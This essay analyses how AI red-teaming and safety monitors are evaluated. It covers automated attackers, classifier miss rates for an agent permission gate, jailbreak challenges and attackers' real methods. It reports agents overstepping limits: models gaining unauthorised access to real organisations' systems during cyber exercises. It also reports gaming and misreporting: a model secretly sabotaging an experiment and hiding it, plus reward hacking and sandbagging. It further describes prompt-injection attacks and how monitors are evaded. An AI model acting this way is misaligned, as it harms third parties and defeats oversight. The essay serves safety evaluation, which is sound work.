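Suppose there are 100 strategies, half of them easy to find and half hard. People and automated attackers each find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 50 strategies each, with 41 in common. The formula then estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59, so the estimate implies that about two remain undiscovered, when the actual number is 41.

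Anthropic's figures are just as sensitive. If Anvil found only a quarter of the strategies that people missed, rather than 62.5%, the six that only Anvil found would mean that people missed 24 in total, 18 of which are still undiscovered. The published counts don't rule this out.

Any starting strategies that Anvil received from earlier human campaigns would also count as shared, even though Anvil didn't find them itself. That would inflate the overlap and make the search look more complete than it was.

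Sampling also makes the comparison less reliable. Anvil may have used some of the "people-only" strategies in records that Anthropic didn't sample, and people may have used some of the Anvil-only strategies in unsampled records. A strategy that appears once in thousands of attempts is unlikely to show up in either sample, so the estimate mostly reflects common strategies. If the sample of human records was larger, that alone would tend to produce more people-only clusters.

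Finally, Claude sorted the records into clusters. It might have put an unfamiliar human strategy in a familiar cluster, which would again inflate the overlap. Having people independently sort some of the same records would show how often this happens.

Even a perfect version of this calculation would cover only the strategies that these two kinds of attacker could find under the rules of this test, because strategies that neither could find don't affect the overlap.

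### What counts as one strategy?

The number of strategies also depends on how finely someone divides them. If the categories are very broad, people and automated attackers will both have found all of them, and the formula will estimate that none remain undiscovered. If every distinct wording counts as its own strategy, the two groups will have almost none in common, and the estimated total will be enormous. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero.

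Much smaller changes also make a difference. The first row below contains Anthropic's counts, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| How the clusters might change | People only | Both | Anvil only | Estimated undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 30 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Nine people-only clusters are really variants of shared ones | 9 | 30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Ten shared clusters came from researchers, and Anvil would not have found them | 28 | 20 | 6 | 8.4 |
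| In ten shared clusters, people and Anvil were really doing different things | 28 | 20 | 16 | 22.4 |

In the last row, a stricter sorter splits a third of the shared clusters in two, and the estimated number of undiscovered strategies rises sixfold. So the estimate of four is best read as a sign that the two searches overlapped heavily at the level of detail Claude happened to choose.

The most useful level of detail for a developer is probably the one at which a single fix works for a whole cluster. If training a classifier on the human attacks in a cluster also stops Anvil's attacks in that cluster, it makes sense to treat the cluster as one strategy. If Anvil's attacks still work, the cluster is too broad. Anthropic has the records and classifiers to run this test, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

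Researchers also have to choose whether to count the harms attackers pursue or the methods they use, since two attacks may share one but not the other. Anthropic's eight questions fixed the harms in advance, so its clusters mainly reflect differences in method.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can succeed very often with only a few strategies. Anvil had a perfect score in the cyber tests but relied mainly on two broad families of strategy. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five probing attempts in a row, according to 智东西. Each agent stops once it has found one way through, instead of looking for others.

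Reinforcement learning can make this narrowness worse because it makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. An attacker rewarded only for success may find one attack that works and keep producing near-copies of it. Perez and colleagues' repetitive attacker was an early example. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

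Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured this trade-off and tried to reduce it in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 to draw unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They measured diversity by comparing numerical representations of the attacks' text, giving less similar attacks higher scores. They also scored diversity of style separately, trying to compare how the requests were made regardless of what was requested.

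| How they produced the attacks | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An earlier method that penalises similarity to previous batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| New method, rewarding overall diversity | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| New method, rewarding style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

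The first two rows are the most extreme examples of the problem. Prompting produced varied attacks that almost never worked, while training for success produced attacks that nearly always worked but were almost identical.

The new method has two stages. First, a language model generates a long list of goals, or converts an existing collection of attacks into goals, and writes a specific test of success for each one. Then the attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts as it goes. After the first attempt, it earns a diversity reward:

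diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

The team multiplied this by the reward for success, so an attack got almost no reward if it failed or exactly copied an earlier one. They also penalised long attacks, because the attackers had learned to make attacks look original by adding arbitrary text.

Rewarding overall diversity lowered the success rate per attempt from 96% to 86%. But when the team counted only the best attempt in each series of ten, the attackers with and without this reward both succeeded every time. A tester who wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible therefore loses very little by asking for variety.

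However, the 86% is the share of attempts that produced anything unsafe according to OpenAI's general moderation tool. The new method's attackers achieved the particular goal they had been given only about 3% of the time. They had largely learned to ignore their instructions and provoke whatever unsafe content was easiest to get.

A second experiment, on prompt injection, avoided this loophole because it measured success only with the goal-specific test. The version that rewarded overall diversity succeeded in 42% of attempts, with a diversity score of 0.20, while prompting alone succeeded in 2%, with a score of 0.23. A diversity reward seems to work best when no single trick can satisfy the definition of success.

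Diversity scores have much the same weakness as cluster counts. Beutel and colleagues looked at examples from the earlier method in the third row and found the attacks fairly uniform, although the scores had suggested they were reasonably diverse. They concluded that the field still lacked an agreed way to measure diversity.

### Can automated attackers find anything new?

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Nasr and colleagues designed their search program to maintain a varied pool of attacks. It grouped candidates by length and diversity and kept the best in each group. The program tried many kinds of disguise, format and language, but the team saw no strategy in the results that was completely new to the research literature or the internet.

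This is not very surprising, since the language model that wrote the attacks had presumably learned from much of the same literature. The finding also comes from an informal look at the results, rather than a count like Anthropic's. The program did not need new ideas to break most of the defences in the study.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more inventive attacker, a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker sent a proposed injection to a simulator, which ran the agent and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise the injection several times before settling on a final version.

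Earlier automated attacks had mostly produced simple failures, such as outputting a particular phrase or making a single unwanted tool call. This attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

The attacker also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in reports from outside the company. One new class of attacks led OpenAI to release a retrained model and strengthen the safeguards around it.

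These results are good evidence that a trained attacker can find strategies that a particular group of people missed. They don't show how far it went beyond that group, because OpenAI doesn't say how many new strategies there were or how large the human campaign was. The announcement also doesn't say whether people found strategies that the attacker missed. Anthropic's clusters are more informative here because they count what each side found that the other didn't.

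Better information may explain part of the difference between the two automated attackers. OpenAI's attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outside users. Some of its strategies might be very hard to discover without that access, though an outsider could still find them by chance. OpenAI considers the access an advantage over real attackers because it lets the company find and fix weaknesses first.

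The two teams may also have meant different things by "new". Nasr and colleagues were looking for something that had never been published, whereas OpenAI compared its attacker's strategies with its own campaign and with outside reports. OpenAI might count a variation on a known strategy as new when Nasr and colleagues would not, so the problem of cluster size arises here too.

Sometimes people or automated attackers miss a family of attacks because of how the testers set up the comparison. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defences with reported attack success rates below 10% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The automated attacks behind those figures sent only one message. People, who could hold longer conversations, achieved success rates above 70%, and the researchers collected 537 of their multi-turn jailbreaks.

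The programs never had the chance to try what the people did, so those results don't show that people were more creative. When an evaluation limits either side to one kind of interaction, its results tend to make that restriction look like a lack of ability in the attacker.

Anthropic's eight fixed questions kept both human and automated attackers from discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to ask about. OpenAI has used some of its human campaigns to look for such harms, asking testers to explore areas that its policies did not clearly cover. The company then had to decide whether what they found was a violation, and in some cases whether it needed a new policy.

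## Which test results have matched failures in real use?

Developers can rarely check a red-teaming result against what later happens in real use. In the two clearest cases, both from Anthropic, the tests correctly showed which safeguard was better but did not accurately predict how often it would fail.

A test's predictive validity is the extent to which it predicts what happens outside the test. A test of a monitor could predict the level of failure, so that a monitor that misses 5% of harmful cases in the test also misses about 5% in use. It could also predict how versions rank, so that if version B misses a smaller share of harmful cases than version A in the test, it also does so in use.

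A test can rank monitors correctly but be badly wrong about how often they miss attacks. If testers use unusually hard attacks, version A of a monitor might miss 40% and version B 20%, while in real use they miss 4% and 2%. The ranking is enough for a developer who only has to choose which version to release, but a customer deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight needs to know the miss rate in real use.

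The ranking can also be wrong if the test's mix of harmful cases is unrealistic. Suppose version A misses 5% of disguised attacks and 40% of overeager actions, while version B misses 40% of disguised attacks and 5% of overeager actions. In a test where 90% of the cases are disguised attacks and the rest are overeager actions, A misses 8.5% overall and B misses 36.5%, so the developer releases A. If 90% of the harmful cases in real use are overeager actions, A misses 36.5% and B would have missed only 8.5%.

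### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Anthropic also used Anvil to test the classifiers that keep its models from revealing their hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports that as the classifiers improved, the company replayed a static attack set, let Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in live customer traffic.

| Measure | Earlier classifiers | Newer classifiers |
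|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on the static attack set | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions leaked, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions leaked, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Both tests ranked the newer classifiers above the older ones, and the newer ones also did better on live traffic. However, almost any two measures that improve over the same few months will appear to match, and Anthropic acknowledges that it made several other improvements to its defences during this period.

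Some of those improvements probably affected the same attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new measures against distillation, in which a competitor harvests a model's outputs on an industrial scale to copy its abilities. Such a competitor presumably counts the model's hidden reasoning among the things it most wants. Early evidence suggests that the new measures cut the amount of harvested data by 90% to 99%.

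If the new measures drove away the most skilled attackers, the success rate would fall even if the classifiers stayed the same. Suppose skilled attackers make 100 attempts and succeed in half of them, while everyone else makes 400 attempts and succeeds in 10%. The overall success rate is 18%. If the skilled attackers leave, it drops to 10%, a fall roughly as large as the one on Opus 5.

Anthropic could separate these effects by rolling out a new classifier to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. Running the old classifier silently on current traffic would be easier, but the comparison would be less fair, because attackers have adapted to the new classifier and may have dropped attacks that only the old one would miss.

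The static attack set underestimated how often the classifier would miss live attacks. An extraction can succeed only if the classifier misses it, so the 8.1% success rate on Opus 5 means the classifier missed at least 8.1% of live attempts. That is about 20 times the 0.4% miss rate on the static set, assuming both figures come from similar versions of the classifier. The gap is unsurprising because developers can learn to block every attack on a fixed list, while real attackers keep writing new ones.

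The improvement was smaller against Anvil's adaptive attacks. The newer classifiers roughly tripled the number of requests Anvil needed but did not stop it. Fable 5.1 is the only model with both adaptive and live results, and its adaptive test seems to overstate the risk in real use. Anvil could still cause leaks in half its sessions, while the success rate in live traffic fell to zero. Few real attackers are likely to have Anvil's skill and patience, but the adaptive test may still be the better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do next year.

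The live figures also have weaknesses. 智东西 doesn't say how many attempts the 0% success rate is based on, and 0% would be much stronger evidence after 50,000 attempts than after 50. The rate leaves out any extraction attempt that looked like ordinary use, because Anthropic could count only the attempts it recognised.

Anthropic has also built a faster version of the adaptive test, which uses a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that has worked before. It takes about three hours instead of a day and ranks the classifier versions in the same order as the full test. This shows that the faster test can replace the full one, but it adds no evidence that either predicts what happens in live traffic.

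### Four miss rates for auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, has at least four published miss rates, ranging from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic reported three of them, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest, on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Sample | Size | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
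| Synthetic attempts to smuggle out data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in an experiment | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Real overeager actions by employees' agents | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 253, including harmless ones | 81% | 74% to 87% |

The intervals show how much each rate could vary by chance, given the sample size. The 17%, for example, is about nine missed actions out of 52. The intervals do not account for differences between the sample and real use.

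The difference between 5.7% and 17% is unlikely to be due to chance, because their intervals don't overlap. But the two samples also contain different kinds of harm, so the difference doesn't by itself show that synthetic attacks make a monitor look better than it is. A command that sends data to an outside address is often recognisable as such, whereas an overeager action may be harmful only because the user did not agree to it. To find out whether synthetic cases are easier, Anthropic would have to compare them with real cases of the same kind of harm.

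#### How the 52 real actions were chosen

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the agents in those cases were trying to solve a user's problem. It is the closest thing to a field measurement of auto mode, but it may be too low because the engineers used the same 52 actions to tune the classifier's quick filter, and developers tend to get better results on cases they have tuned against.

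A bigger problem is that the set includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone or something flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

A later experiment by Anthropic makes it possible to see how much this kind of selection can matter. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

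| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had built a test set only from the commands that people refused, auto mode would have missed 6 of 143, or 4.2%. Its miss rate on all the commands was 11%. People and the classifier tended to catch the same commands, so that test set would have made the classifier look better.

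The 52 real actions probably have a similar bias, though its size is unknown. Some came from later reviews rather than refusals, and Anthropic's employees may be more alert than paid testers working on someone else's code.

#### What the ambiguous tasks represent

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts for routine server and software maintenance. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left out something important, such as which files to change or how far to go. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the team compared auto mode's decisions with an answer key.

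Of these actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because auto mode allows routine edits to a project's own files without checking them. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it flagged 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than guessing. The answer key may have specified what the user meant in cases where the classifier had no way to know.

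If auto mode missed 81% of all the harmful actions but only 70.3% of those it checked, about 36% of the harmful actions must have gone unchecked, and even a perfect classifier would have missed those.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the two workloads differ. Their tasks all focus on one difficult situation, so the 81% shouldn't be read as a miss rate for ordinary coding. But that situation does occur in real use. Anthropic's own examples of overeager behaviour include agents that received vague requests to "clean up old branches" or "cancel my job". The 81% becomes more relevant as users write such requests more often.

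Since Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The current version may do better on the same prompts, which would be worth testing.

#### The same systems on two test sets

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own approval system for coding agents with six existing ones, and the existing systems' results also varied greatly with the test set. On one set of 682 tasks, the existing systems let the agent cause harm in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks. On a set of 102 tasks where the harm came from a tool that the command ran, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%. Auto mode was one of the six, but the team replaced both the agent and the classifier's model with other companies' models, so the results do not apply directly to Anthropic's product.

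Wu and colleagues paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Systems that judged only the text blocked both versions. Without the twins, a tester would have credited those systems with detecting harm when they were only reacting to the command.

### Auto mode against manual approval

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, including only those from account holders who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

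In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, the model took a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm in this range includes deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

If the field data are sound, the experiment with paid testers correctly ranked auto mode as safer than manual approval, but was less accurate about the size of the difference. In the experiment, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. In the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was 2.6 times as common under manual approval as under auto mode.

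The gap may be smaller because the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, while real users could lose their own files. Another possible reason is that every session in the experiment included one dangerous command, whereas most harm in real use depends on whether the agent attempts something dangerous at all.

The field comparison could be misleading because users chose their own mode. People may prefer manual approval for important production systems, where the same mistake does more damage. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. Anthropic also looked only at flagged sessions, so the comparison would be biased if its safety systems detected harm more reliably in one mode than in the other. Randomly assigning the default mode to new users would give a much more reliable comparison.

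How often a monitor blocks actions does not show how often it stops dangerous ones. Gusto, which uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But Anthropic also found that auto mode wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). Twenty-six calls is not many for a coding agent, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

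### A perfect score, then a working attack

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which no prompt injection succeeded across 72 scenarios, each run ten times against three Claude models in auto mode. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on one of those models, Opus 5, in auto mode.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger's main attack succeeded in three of five runs. A variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these were small samples and not a general attack success rate.

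The two results are compatible. The commissioned test showed that auto mode resisted a particular set of attacks, and Rehberger showed that at least one attack outside that set worked. Repeating a scenario ten times shows whether an attack that usually fails will sometimes succeed, but it doesn't test scenarios outside the 72. Trajectory Labs' attacks were also a static set, whereas a researcher can look for whatever works on the current model.

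Neither result estimates how often prompt injections succeed against real users. Trajectory Labs' result of zero depends on the scenarios it chose, and Rehberger reported an attack because it worked. The risk in practice depends on how many attackers find such an attack before Anthropic fixes it, and how many users they reach.

The commissioned test was more useful for ranking some systems than others. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer on, so the reviewer helped against these attacks. The test could show little about auto mode, because attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded even without it. If their 0.09% success rate is an average over three models, only about two in 2,160 attempts succeeded.

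Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Trajectory Labs connected every model to the browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers campaigns

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a campaign in which 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype of the classifiers. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden queries, but nobody found one.

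Anthropic then opened a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so the weakness the public found does not show that the invited testers had overlooked one. The invited testers attacked a prototype that was stricter than Anthropic would have wanted to deploy. It refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The public attacked a later, more practical version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more of users' harmless requests than the unprotected model did.

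The results could have differed by chance even if the systems had been identical. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour campaign would find none about 44% of the time. Effort per person was also similar, at around 16 hours for each invited tester and 11 for each public participant.

The length of the challenge also affected the result. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and all four successes came in the last two days. If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, the results of the two campaigns would have appeared to match. The company also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have persuaded some participants to keep going.

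The public challenge was still a test, not a sample of real attacks. Anthropic points out two ways it was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, when in real use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. However, the one-week limit made the challenge harder, since a real attacker has more time.

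Later classifiers have followed a similar pattern. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which refused 0.05% of production traffic, but participants in a later bug bounty submitted a few candidate universal jailbreaks. The attackers had changed by then, and the classifiers may have changed too.

Anthropic acknowledges that the US and UK government experts who tested the classifiers found weaknesses both before and after the classifiers went into use. Evidently, the same testers can still find weaknesses after a successful round of testing before release.

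### Misses that nobody counted

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how often the monitor fails in real use. That rate is usually unknown, because a missed attack looks like harmless traffic until something else reveals it.

Suppose a month's traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations and a monitor flags 600 of them, so its true miss rate is 40%. User reports and spot checks reveal another 50. The operator now knows about 650 and calculates a miss rate of 50 in 650, or 7.7%. A new detection method then finds 150 more, which raises the calculated rate to 200 in 800, or 25%, even though the monitor has not changed.

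Anthropic began using self-assessment, in which Claude checks its own conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If Anthropic had calculated a miss rate from its earlier detections, it would have counted that misuse as harmless.

Self-assessment may find more partly because it takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. Each verdict includes the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic has also used the results to improve its other classifiers.

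However, the method can't reveal everything that the other monitors miss. If a user has persuaded Claude that a dangerous request is legitimate, Claude may well repeat the mistake when it assesses the conversation. Monitors built on similar models may fail for the same reasons, which makes comparing them less useful.

Human review of randomly chosen conversations would avoid this problem if reviewers could recognise the harm. But harmful conversations are rare. If one in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100, which is still a small sample for estimating a miss rate.

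Even a search for specific incidents in a known set of records can miss some of them. In July 2026, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

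A monitor can also fail because it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that no human or automated attacker would have found by testing the filters, since the filters may have worked perfectly. Finding it requires checking that every conversation that should pass through a monitor does.

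## Does the answer change when the adversary is the AI agent itself?

The answer does change. A strong automated attacker is a reasonable stand-in for a person trying to misuse a model, though it is probably better equipped than most real attackers. But every available stand-in for the agent itself differs from it in some important way. People may not think as the agent does, a model told to misbehave may not try very hard, and a model trained to evade the monitor may be far worse than any model in use.

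### Matching the test to the adversary

A test attacker should resemble the adversary it stands for in its goals, access, skill and persistence. A mismatch can make the test overstate or understate the monitor's strength. Testing with a volunteer who gives up after an hour overstates how well the monitor would do against a spy agency, and testing with a program that can see the monitor's scores understates how well it would do against someone with only a chat window.

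Security researchers have had this argument about older kinds of detector. In academic studies, the attacker often computes gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the detector's verdict. This normally requires access to the detector's internal parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real-world attack. The phishing pages they studied had got past a commercial detector with simple changes.

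*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to systems that monitor network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's parameters, and its designers never meant them to query it. Defences against gradient attacks therefore use a lot of resources there for little benefit.

However, some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, and an attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random variants and keeps the best. A realistic test should leave out only attacks that need access a real attacker could not get, so it should include searches that rely on many ordinary queries.

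A mismatch in goals can be just as misleading. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied when a model would violate a written description of its intended character. Programs that optimise prompts find strings that real users are unlikely to type, and static tests miss rare failures, so the team searched for categories of user request that lead to violations and are general enough to come up in real use. They tested a model's behaviour, but a similar search could look for kinds of everyday request that lead to overeager actions a monitor misses.

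### What real attackers have

The best recent evidence about people who misuse models is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what some capable attackers do but are weak evidence about typical misuse.

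Many of these attackers had automated their work. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. The products were conventional security software rather than AI monitors, but the group was an adaptive attacker, so a static attack set would represent it poorly.

A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates, ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products. The group tested copies of the products in its own laboratory, where their makers could not see the failed attempts. An attacker usually can't obtain a copy of a monitor that runs only on a developer's servers, and so has to practise on the live service, where the developer has a chance to notice.

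Stolen accounts reduce that advantage. One activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. Anthropic points out that such keys give an attacker free computing power and hide the attacker's identity, because the activity appears to come from the keys' owners. A test that ends when the operator bans the attacker's first account would therefore underestimate some real attackers.

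Anthropic also found that the skill shown in an attack no longer reveals much about who is behind it. Lone operators had sustained campaigns against several victims, work that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Testers who distinguish between amateurs with a chat window and governments with large staffs may be relying on a difference that AI has already reduced.

All the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, or Anthropic's monitors may have missed some misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on earlier Anthropic data in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, adds that a developer sees only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may use open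 models to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what they can do.

### Could an outsider build Anvil?

Results from Anvil may not carry over to these attackers, because Anthropic switched off the safeguards of the Claude model that drives it. When the safeguards were on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions. If the remaining 3% were as productive as sessions run without safeguards, an outsider would need about 33 times as many sessions to achieve the same results. They could need even more, because the sessions that got through may have been the least ambitious. Blocked sessions also put an account at risk.

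An outsider can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so this attacker would be weaker than Anvil, but perhaps not for long. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safeguards from 22 models and had them attack others. More capable models were better attackers, with average success rising roughly in line with scores on a general knowledge test.

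Anvil is therefore a reasonable forecast of what a well-equipped outsider might have several months later. It is imperfect because Anvil also has tools for probing classifier scores, which a better open-weight model would not provide. The forecast is still useful because a monitor may stay in use for many months, and the developer wants to fix its weaknesses before outsiders can find them. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

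Anthropic built Anvil to exceed the attackers it already knew about. When it set its goal for automated red-teaming in February 2026, it said that future attackers might be more sophisticated than anything its bug bounty could simulate. It hoped to stay ahead of even state-sponsored groups with large teams devoted to bypassing its safeguards. For that purpose, a test attacker that is too strong is a much smaller problem than one that is too weak, though excess strength matters more when estimating this month's miss rate.

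### Three kinds of misbehaving agent

Unlike an outside attacker, an AI agent is already inside the system, with tools and a legitimate task, and it has no account that could be banned. It may have read far more of the user's code than the user has. It usually can't practise against the monitor hundreds of times before it acts, unless it did so during training.

How hard an agent tries to avoid detection depends on why it misbehaves:

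| Why the agent misbehaves | Effort to avoid detection | Where testers can get examples |
|---|---|---|
| It makes an error or oversteps while pursuing its task | Usually none, though some agents conceal what they did | Records of real use and of ordinary evaluations |
| Someone instructs it to misbehave | As much as the instruction and its own willingness produce | Runs with a prompt that asks for misbehaviour |
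| Its training rewarded reaching a goal undetected | Whatever the training rewarded | Models trained for the purpose |

#### Misbehaviour nobody asked for

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a naturally occurring case. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

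That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%. Elsewhere, comparable behaviour is extremely rare. After finding the four earlier incidents of unauthorised access, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

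Most of the transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a rate of misbehaviour per opportunity. But the contrast with nine in 43 shows that misbehaviour depends heavily on the situation. A tester who collects natural incidents will have very few severe ones, and they may all come from similar circumstances. The four earlier incidents all happened in tests built by one outside partner, and each time Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

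Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can have either fault without trying to deceive a monitor. If it has rationalized an action as allowed, it may not try to hide the action, and a monitor that looks mainly for concealment could miss it.

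Less dramatic misbehaviour is easier to collect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents from the public dataset SWE-chat. It used real transcripts partly to avoid evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. However, real transcripts aren't labelled, so someone has to decide which actions were harmful and will overlook some.

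Agents sometimes hide misbehaviour without being told to. In July 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which models objected to the AI research they were asked to do. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered one experiment so it could not work, let it appear to have succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it. A test set of naturally occurring misbehaviour should therefore include concealed cases as well as clumsy ones, where testers can find them.

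#### Misbehaviour on instruction

Because natural cases are scarce, testers often tell a model to misbehave and check whether the monitor detects it. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes both natural and prompted cases in its 10,919 records of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these records, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some problem behaviour.

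METR had prompted 1,505 of those 1,676 runs. The other 171, about one in ten, were natural. Most of the natural runs involved reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating or ignoring the task's rules. Most of the prompted runs involved sabotage or sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

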